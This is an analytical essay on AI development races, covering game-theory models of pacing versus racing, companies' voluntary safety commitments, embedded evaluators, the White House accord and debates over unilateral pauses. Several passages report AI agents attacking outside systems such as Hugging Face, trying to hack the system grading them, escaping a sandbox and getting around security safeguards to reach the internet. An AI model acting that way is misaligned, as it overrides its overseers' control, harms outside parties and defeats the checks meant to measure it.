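In a 2023 essay for Time, the AI researcher Katja Grace compared AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person thinks that the ice may break if he sprints, but that he can sprint more carefully than his neighbor Bob, who might sprint anyway. In an ordinary arms race one of the competitors can win, but in an AI race the winner may be the AI, in which case rushing is a losing move even for a purely selfish developer.

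AI companies may be racing even if racing isn't in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, responds to people who say the companies are obviously racing by pointing out that chess champions may play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Predicting that companies will race is different from claiming that racing is rational, though Grace suspects this distinction is too subtle for most people to keep in mind. The distinction matters because people cite the need to win as a reason to impose risks on others, and as a reason not to bother negotiating with rivals they assume are committed to racing.

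Grace is right that developers' behavior doesn't settle which game they are playing. The formulas don't settle it either without estimates of the chance of disaster, who would suffer from it, and how much being first is worth, and people disagree about all three.

According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more. At those odds, their companies would be in a stag hunt if they thought a disaster at least nine times as bad as winning is good. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, applies the same reasoning to states and stresses that they act on the risk they perceive. It finds that perceived risk has been rising, but that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

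Who bears the cost matters just as much. Changing only who bears the cost of 40 in Abraham and colleagues' example illustrates this.

| Who bears the cost of 40 | Best choice for each country |
|---|---|
| Only a country that accelerates | Baseline, whatever the other does |
| Both countries, if either accelerates | Whatever the other does (stag hunt) |
| Only outsiders | Accelerate, whatever the other does |

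AI developers need to trust one another because a disaster would harm careful and reckless developers alike. If recklessness harmed only the reckless developer, each would hold back for its own sake, without any agreement. Mutual trust would not slow developers down if the harm fell only on outsiders.

The value of being first depends on who is deciding. Grace writes in Time that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. One reader of the 2026 essay added that for an individual, getting superintelligence soon could mean living for a very long time instead of dying of old age. With a 20 percent chance of disaster, the game is a stag hunt only for someone who thinks disaster is more than four times as bad as winning is good. An executive who expects to gain enormously may therefore face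 a prisoner's dilemma when most of the company's customers, at the same level of risk, would face a stag hunt.

### Keeping pace with safety

AI companies can do more than race or hold back. They can slow down a little, watch their rivals and speed up again. Drew Fudenberg, who helped prove the folk theorem for players who discount the future, and Andrew Koh study this kind of race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention.

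At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, but once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time. The rate of disaster, called the hazard, may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever.

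Until then, firm i earns profits at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_i is its own capability and A_j its rival's. The number α says how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β says how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose that a period is a year, r is 0.2, α − β is 0.1, g is 0.5, and the hazard has the same value λ everywhere above the threshold. The firms start level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at the speed of safety, so their profits grow by 0.05 a year without any danger. For each dollar of current annual profit, the future is then worth

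1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.2 − 0.05) = 6.67.

If both race, their profits grow by 0.1 a year, but the hazard works like extra discounting:

1/(r + λ − (α − β)) = 1/(0.1 + λ).

Pacing together beats racing together when λ is above 0.05. The general condition is λ > (1 − g)(α − β), and r cancels out. Impatience matters only if the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, because impatient firms care less about the greater danger later in the race.

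A hazard of 0.05 is about a 5 percent chance of disaster every year, or 39 percent over ten years. If the danger is lower than this, both firms prefer racing, so it isn't a trap for them. The public may not prefer it, since the firms in this model count a disaster only as the loss of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to others.

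This calculation compares two futures that the firms might share. It doesn't show that either firm would stick to its part, which an equilibrium requires. For pacing, though, a firm deciding whether to stick to its part faces the same comparison. If the firm starts racing, its rival sees this at once and races too, so the firm only exchanges joint pacing for joint racing. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium whenever the firms prefer it to racing, and a grim trigger is one way to sustain it.

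Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher level of risk. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens, it can avoid the hazard λ by keeping to the threshold for a while, but it gives up growth of (1 − g)α in its own profits. Slowing down does not reduce its loss from β, because the rival's progress hurts it just as much either way. The leader therefore gains by slowing down when λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 if α is 0.3 and β is 0.2.

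| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.33 | 6.67 | Racing only |
| 0.06 | 6.25 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | 5.00 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 3.33 | 6.67 | Pacing only |

Between 0.05 and 0.15, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Both would rather pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down, because the result depends on what its rival does after catching up. A leader that slows down to find out may lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard grows with distance, a leader that slows until its rival draws level, and then sees the rival race on, ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

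Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.10. Safety research therefore makes firms' systems safer and also makes the firms more willing to wait.

Firms already well above the threshold may find it too late to pace. They would have to pause until safety caught up, with no growth in the meantime and their existing systems still dangerous. Two evenly matched firms would accept a pause of up to about seven months if the hazard is 0.06, or a little over two years if it is 0.10. If safety needs longer than that to catch up, they keep racing.

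### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice at once that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that only deployment reveals the capability to the rival, earns profits and creates danger. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead that its rival can't undo by racing later.

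The gain from breaking ranks now matters. The firms in the example can't sustain pacing at a hazard below 0.05. At 0.06, they can sustain it only if the lag is no longer than about eight months. At 0.10, the limit rises to about four years, and above 0.15 they can sustain pacing however long the lag is. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every hazard, because a firm that is level with a racing rival doesn't make the world safer by slowing down alone.

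Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators like those Amodei promised to let into Anthropic. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know more about one another. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response restrains them both.

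In the model, firms always know exactly where the safety threshold is, which makes cooperation easier. Real developers don't know, and neither did the students whose cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The model's lag also makes secret progress harmless until deployment, whereas a dangerous AI system could cause a disaster inside the company that built it.

### When the disaster cancels out

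Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous shared danger won't slow the race. Two players, such as the United States and China, are each able to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader wins a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are

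leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player deploys if leading is better than following. The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines and cancels out, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision. Deploying is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose the follower gets nothing (S = 0), π is 80 percent, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each player rushes to deploy something it expects to be harmed by. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, to 262.5, where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. If D is 10,000, the region extends to about 2,500. Tan infers that smaller accidents won't serve as warnings that slow the race.

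In Tan's model, however, the follower sees no chance that the leader will also wait. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the cost c also cancels out, but only if the rival accelerates. Tan defends the difference by saying that Abraham and colleagues model the moment before a race begins, whereas in a race already underway the rival accelerates by default. Suppose instead that, if a player waits, there is some chance that its rival will wait too and nobody will deploy.

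| Player's expected payoff | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys first | −130 | −1,930 |
| Waits, and its rival deploys | −200 | −2,000 |
| Waits, and its rival waits too | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting is better if the rival waits with a probability above | 35% | 3.5% |

In both columns, deploying first is still worth 70 more than letting the rival deploy. But if there is even a small chance that the rival will wait, the size of the disaster now matters, and a larger disaster makes waiting more attractive. Tan's model and the stag hunt models therefore imply the same choice against a rival who is certain to go ahead, but they differ on whether rivals are certain to do so, and algebra can't determine which is right. Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits a company that can watch its rivals and reverse its decisions, while Tan's better fits one that expects a single irreversible launch with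 no warning.

Tan also shows what happens when each player thinks its own AGI would be safer. If a player puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, its expected loss from letting the rival deploy is 300 instead of 200 when D is 1,000. It should then wait only if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is above 57 percent, up from 35. When D is 10,000, this threshold rises from 3.5 to 36 percent. The player is like the sprinter on the ice who trusts himself more than Bob. The result also fits the altruistic reason for staying ahead that Zarkesh described at Anthropic. People who most fear a disaster may have the strongest reason to race if they also think they are the safest people to build AGI.

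In Tan's model, sharing the prize would remove the pressure. With the numbers above, the follower would have to receive about 49 percent of V for competing players to wait as long as someone who counted both players' losses would want. A deposit that the leader forfeits by deploying an uncertified system would also help, but Tan concedes that nobody could post one large enough to match the ruin of the whole world.

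### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure what makes companies race. Gan considers three labs going through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A lab that reaches the end of this period earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out the future profits of all three.

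Delay is useful because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan asks how much one more month must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. A racing lab with Gan's numbers requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points, which has three parts:

| Reason for wanting to arrive sooner | Required reduction in hazard per month of delay |
|---|---|
| Discounting of future profits | 0.25 points |
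| Ignoring the danger to the other labs' profits | 0.5 points |
| Better odds of winning the prize | 7.5 points |

A common rule, which sets one research share for all three labs to maximize their joint payoff, requires only 0.25 points. Someone has to win the prize whatever the common pace is, so the labs as a group gain nothing by hurrying. Racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6 percent chance.

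The prize accounts for less of the risk than the table might suggest, because the motives multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates will respond three times as strongly to any reward for speed. Removing the race for the prize first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the possible improvement. If labs first start counting the danger they pose to one another, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the race then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The average of these two shares is 65 percent. When Gan assumes that racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent.

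These are illustrations, not measurements of real companies. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, then set the strength of the contest for the prize to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two motives, impatience and disregard for rivals' losses, leave unexplained. Still, the calculation shows that those two motives can't explain such fast racing on their own if the danger is as great as in the scenario.

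Like Armstrong and colleagues, Gan finds that danger increases with the number of competitors. Gan calculates a 53 percent chance of catastrophe with two labs and an 81 percent chance with four or five, assuming that the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab adds its own hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

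If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so each would slow to the coordinated pace on its own. Publishing findings differs from telling rivals how capable one's models are while keeping the methods secret. Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases come late, leave some research private, and help foreign competitors.

Gan also calculates what happens if only one lab adopts the very slow pace of the common rule. The other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, rather than speeding up to take advantage of the first lab's slower pace, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

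## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

AI companies have no common rule on pace like the one Gan describes. Since 2023 they have mostly made promises, which may be cheap talk, costly signals or binding commitments, depending on what a company would lose by making or breaking them.

### Promises that the companies could rewrite

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House, including to let outsiders test their models and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies joined over the next year or so. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did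 worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. Some may have had good defenses that they didn't disclose, but a rival deciding whether to trust them couldn't know that.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies defining which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Anthropic already had such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Under it, the company would pause training more powerful models if it didn't have the safety measures that the policy required for their capabilities.

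A promise of this kind is worth more than a general promise to be careful, because the company writes the test before it knows what it would lose by failing, though it can still change the test later. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

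OpenAI's clause resembles a trigger strategy in a repeated game. It could discourage a rival from cutting corners if the rival would prefer both companies to be careful rather than both careless. If the rival doesn't have that preference, the clause lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone.

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Anthropic's 2023 policy tied a pause to written tests that outsiders could read, whereas the 2026 promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, so outsiders can't tell when it applies.

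### The employees' statement and Amodei's three steps

The 1,386 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked for the government's help but didn't promise to slow down themselves. The statement is therefore cheap talk, but that may still help in a stag hunt. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. Each company now knows that senior people elsewhere share its worry, and that they know this too. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

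Two months later, Amodei explained what had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful ones go wrong. By the summer of 2026, AI was speeding up its own development. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked outside targets, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

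1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to taking it. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks. But Amodei concedes in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball,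 2026) singles out.

According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day that AI development should slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would admit them too. He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports his view that the shift toward safety would have downsides but would be worthwhile to keep people confident in American AI companies.

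Admitting outside evaluators demands more of a company than endorsing a slowdown, which demands very little. A company that planned to race in secret would take a serious risk by giving outsiders badges and laptops. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after his new term for AI. Leaders of six companies signed it with him: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

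1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, both in training and in use. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

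An internal team is little use if executives can ignore it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A board committee can overrule executives, but directors usually answer to shareholders, who may also want speed.

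The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that leaves out a layer faces no penalty comparable to the trade ban threatened under the Montreal Protocol. But outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor or formed a board committee fairly easily, and more easily than they can check the security of its model weights. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows for the possibility of turning them into law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed, but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

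### What slowing down has cost

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. A company that can't contain its own model has selfish reasons to stop, so these delays are weak evidence about whether OpenAI would slow down to protect others.

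Anthropic's delay is more informative in this respect. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained, in a statement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had at the time, and that no incident had forced the delay. The company will wait longer if progress on safety is unsatisfactory in January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

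*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work that advances its models to projects such as alignment. The company will try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did then.

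The delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than this suggests. One of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway. In that case, even a company determined to race could have made the same announcement. Another reader replied that an insider would expose such a public deception. That is a reasonable guess, and embedded evaluators could check whether the delay changed the company's plans if they can see how it had planned to use its computers.

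Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can reflect other news, but investors do not seem to have thought the company was making a painful sacrifice. AI stocks fell in September when the heads of several companies called for a general slowdown. Investors may object much more to a whole industry slowing down than to one company waiting six weeks.

The 14-day wait is short compared with today's development cycles, but it could matter more later. If a company trains a new frontier model every six months and each one helps build the next, waiting two weeks lengthens the cycle by about 8 percent. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it. However, researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

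| Promise or action | What a company planning to race would lose by it | What stops the company from going back on it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul commitments | Very little | Reputation | Mostly cheap talk |
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | Little until a model failed the tests | Reputation, which didn't prevent the change | Cheap talk at first, potentially costly later |
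| Employees' statement | Nothing | It contains no promise to slow down | Cheap talk |
| Embedded evaluators | Secrecy | Outsiders would notice if they left | Costly signal |
| White House accord | Little, except for the outside auditor | Reputation | Mostly cheap talk |
| OpenAI's pauses | Time, but also protection from its own model | Nothing once training resumes | Weak signal |
| Anthropic's delay and transfer of staff | Up to six weeks or more, and the work of over 100 people | Nothing after January | Costly signal, if the delay changed the company's plans |
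| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About two weeks per model at most | Reputation | Small costly signal |

None of these is a binding commitment. Anthropic could make one by signing a multi-year contract with its evaluators that lets them publish their findings and makes the company forfeit a large deposit if it denies them access.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that one company's voluntary restraint can spread through what he calls a "race to the top". A company shows that a safe practice is possible, and others copy it because they would otherwise lose recruits, customers or good press. He says that many of Anthropic's hires came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He claims only that something similar sometimes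 happens with customers and the media.

Recruits and customers who avoid companies with poor safety practices would change those companies' incentives. Suppose a safety practice costs a company $5 million a year, and going without it costs $20 million in lost recruits and customers. A rival that cares only about profit will then adopt it. But it won't accept a delay that costs $2 billion unless refusing would cost it even more in lost recruits and customers. The mechanism therefore works best for cheap practices that outsiders can see. It is much weaker for long delays and for practices such as securing model weights, which recruits can't inspect before they take a job.

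Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but sees a flaw in the evidence for it. Job applicants have to fit Anthropic's culture, so they have a reason to say they admire its safety practices, whether or not those practices are why they applied. Anthropic's rivals could then overestimate how much recruits care about safety. That might do some good for a while, but practices based on this misunderstanding may end once it is corrected.

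Other evidence is mixed. After Anthropic published its scaling policy, OpenAI published its own in December 2023 and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. This looks like copying, although all three companies were also under pressure from governments. When OpenAI and Anthropic later loosened their promises, both cited what competitors might do, so companies also watch one another when weakening their commitments.

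Embedded evaluators are a more recent test of the theory. Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer within days, as the theory predicts. But Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack. Altman therefore had good reasons to welcome outside evaluators even if he wasn't competing with Anthropic for recruits.

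Over a thousand people at competing companies signed the employees' statement expressing worry about speed, so some of the people these companies want to hire probably care about safety. This supports one part of the theory, but it doesn't show how many would take a different job, or less money, because of that concern.

Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz judges, in this essay and in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that requires a real sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company in second place can still improve others' safety practices.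 If so, influencing those practices is a weak reason to be first. Anthropic's example also encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence, and Mowshowitz doesn't think its safety standards are high enough to make up for that.

Nobody has measured how many safety practices have spread through Anthropic's example, or how much its success has sped up its rivals. The theory that its example spreads safety practices is plausible for modest ones, but the main evidence for how strong the effect is remains Amodei's own account.

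### Should the leading company police itself?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but thinks he is the wrong person to decide how fast AI should develop. Anthropic is winning the race, and Karpf argues that every part of the September plan would benefit it. Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, and Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

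A general slowdown can help whichever company is ahead. If a rival is three months behind and every company then works at half speed, the rival will need six months to reach the leader's current position. Amodei is open about this appeal, writing that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

If only the leader delays, the effect is the opposite. When it stops for six weeks and its rival doesn't, a thirteen-week lead shrinks to seven. Calls for everyone to slow down are therefore weak evidence of Amodei's motives, and what Anthropic gives up while others continue is better evidence. When Karpf wrote in September, the company had offered few such concessions except access for evaluators. The November delay is stronger evidence, if it was real. A proposal can also benefit the public even if it suits the company that makes it.

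Karpf's claim that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself is less persuasive. The September essay already called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer, and the November essay called for mandatory testing. But a company that helps write the rules can still shape them in its favor. In October, a draft bill leaked from Anthropic. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill. A month later, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed.

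Karpf's most specific objection concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that, or $80,000, will sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic. One whose pay matches Anthropic's will probably depend on the same funders as the company. Karpf expects something like the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on its client Enron.

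He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. METR had earlier said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it never meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

So far, METR has published findings that its hosts might have preferred to keep private. With Redwood Research, another nonprofit, it wrote a detailed account of how OpenAI lost control of its agents in the Hugging Face attack. It also published an estimate that Anthropic's development had doubled in speed, shortly before Amodei's second essay on slowing down. These publications are some evidence against capture, though capture usually takes years and these arrangements are only months old.

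Evaluators can also be useful without the power to stop a company, because pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model is easier to sustain when rivals can see each other's internal progress. Even the company's right to expel its evaluators is less damaging than Gyges suggests, because an expulsion would warn its rivals. This works only if the evaluators' reports come out before a secret lead becomes decisive and the company cannot edit them.

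Karpf is right, however, that information alone won't protect the public. If an evaluator reports that a company is taking a serious risk, the company's rivals may speed up. Anthropic might do the same, judging by its reason for dropping its promise to pause. Someone outside the race would then have to step in, but under the present promises no company has agreed to obey an outsider.

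## Whether one company should stop alone

No outsider can halt the race, so a company that fears the race has to decide for itself whether to leave. In the autumn of 2026, people who all wanted AI to be safe argued over what such a company should do. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) coined "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He uses it for the view that a worried company, employee or country must stop and warn the public whatever others do, with no plan for what happens if the race continues.

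### Keeping a lead in order to spend it

Alexander, who wrote about Moloch and the polluted lake, wants a global pause, lasting decades if possible. In his blog dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a mutual pause grows exasperated with an opponent who keeps objecting to a unilateral one.

*Against SURA* is about what to do if there is no global pause. Alexander's fallback, Plan C, is for the companies that take alignment seriously (making AI do what people intend) to stay as far ahead as they can. Just before AI becomes superintelligent, they pause together and "burn the lead", using the time before a careless company catches up to do alignment research with the most advanced AI yet built. They release their system just before that company catches up. If they stop today, they lose the lead, and the company that first gets close to superintelligence may not pause there at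 all. Alexander calls Plan C dangerous, but he finds it hard to think of a better plan for a world that can't agree on a pause.

Decker (2026) supports him in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Decker argues that monitoring a model during training and delaying it when something looks risky both cost money, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, partly because it would need robots to keep itself running afterwards. He concludes that a pause now would waste the lead. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the essay, and Decker says his views are independent of the company's.

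Plan C requires companies to stop when stopping is hardest. It depends on the ability to hold development back when safety requires it, which Carlsmith (2026) calls capability restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Alexander accepts that the companies may fail to agree on a pause. They may also have little lead to give up. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

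In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a global pause may well not happen and that much of the hope then lies in Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks working towards a pause conflicts less with Plan C than Alexander claims, because educating politicians, developing tools to verify a pause and persuading companies to take alignment seriously would each help with both. He also thinks a company that continues has to justify doing so, since anyone building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to keep going.

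Mowshowitz's first reply works better for campaigning than for a complete halt, because a company can lobby for a treaty while it races, but it would give up its lead if it stopped. He concedes that extreme forms of stopping alone could damage Plan C.

### What the replaceability argument needs

According to the replaceability argument, a company that stops alone changes nothing, or makes things worse, because someone else will do what it would have done. Alexander and Decker think it would make things worse. Whether they are right depends on how likely other companies are to stop too.

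Take an invented example. If a careful company races on, the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If it stops and the others stop too, the risk is 5 percent. If it stops and they race without it, the risk is 24 percent. Call the chance that the others follow p. The risk if the company stops is then

5p + 24(1 − p) = 24 − 19p,

which is below 20 when p is above 4/19, or about 21 percent. A company that thinks its rivals are three times as likely to race on as to follow should therefore still stop, because the risk falls to 19.25 percent. If the chance that they follow is only 10 percent, stopping raises the risk to 22.1 percent. "The others will carry on" can be the best prediction and still be a poor reason to continue.

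The 24 percent figure is uncertain. When a careful company leaves, its customers and staff may move to careless ones, which raises the risk. But the remaining companies also have one fewer rival. In Gan's model, the other labs slowed down when one did, and the risk fell. If the second effect is larger, stopping reduces the risk even if no other company stops.

There is little evidence about p. The Axios journalist Bradley Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, thinks the main barrier to a pause is that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Rivals and politicians who distrust a company may dismiss its halt as marketing. OpenAI's pauses in August and September didn't halt the industry, but a company that stops because its own model has escaped gives its rivals little reason to stop too.

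### A pause that can end

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops all its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and invites other companies and countries to join. If nobody does, it resumes training.

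Such a conditional pause adds less risk if nobody follows. Suppose the company in the example resumes after three months if nobody has followed, and the lost time raises the risk to 21 percent instead of 24. Pausing then lowers the risk if 21 − 16p is below 20, so p only has to be above 1/16, or about 6 percent.

Rivals might be less impressed by a halt that could soon end. But if a permanent stop had a 30 percent chance of bringing the others along, a conditional pause would need only a 17 percent chance to do just as well. The pause may even be more likely to bring them along, because it gives a rival more reason to join. Under the payoffs in the RAND model's prisoner's dilemma, a rival will race against a company that has stopped for good. But if the company is going to resume, the rival does better to join the pause unless it thinks its chance of building AGI before then is above 42 percent,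 the same threshold as with a grim trigger.

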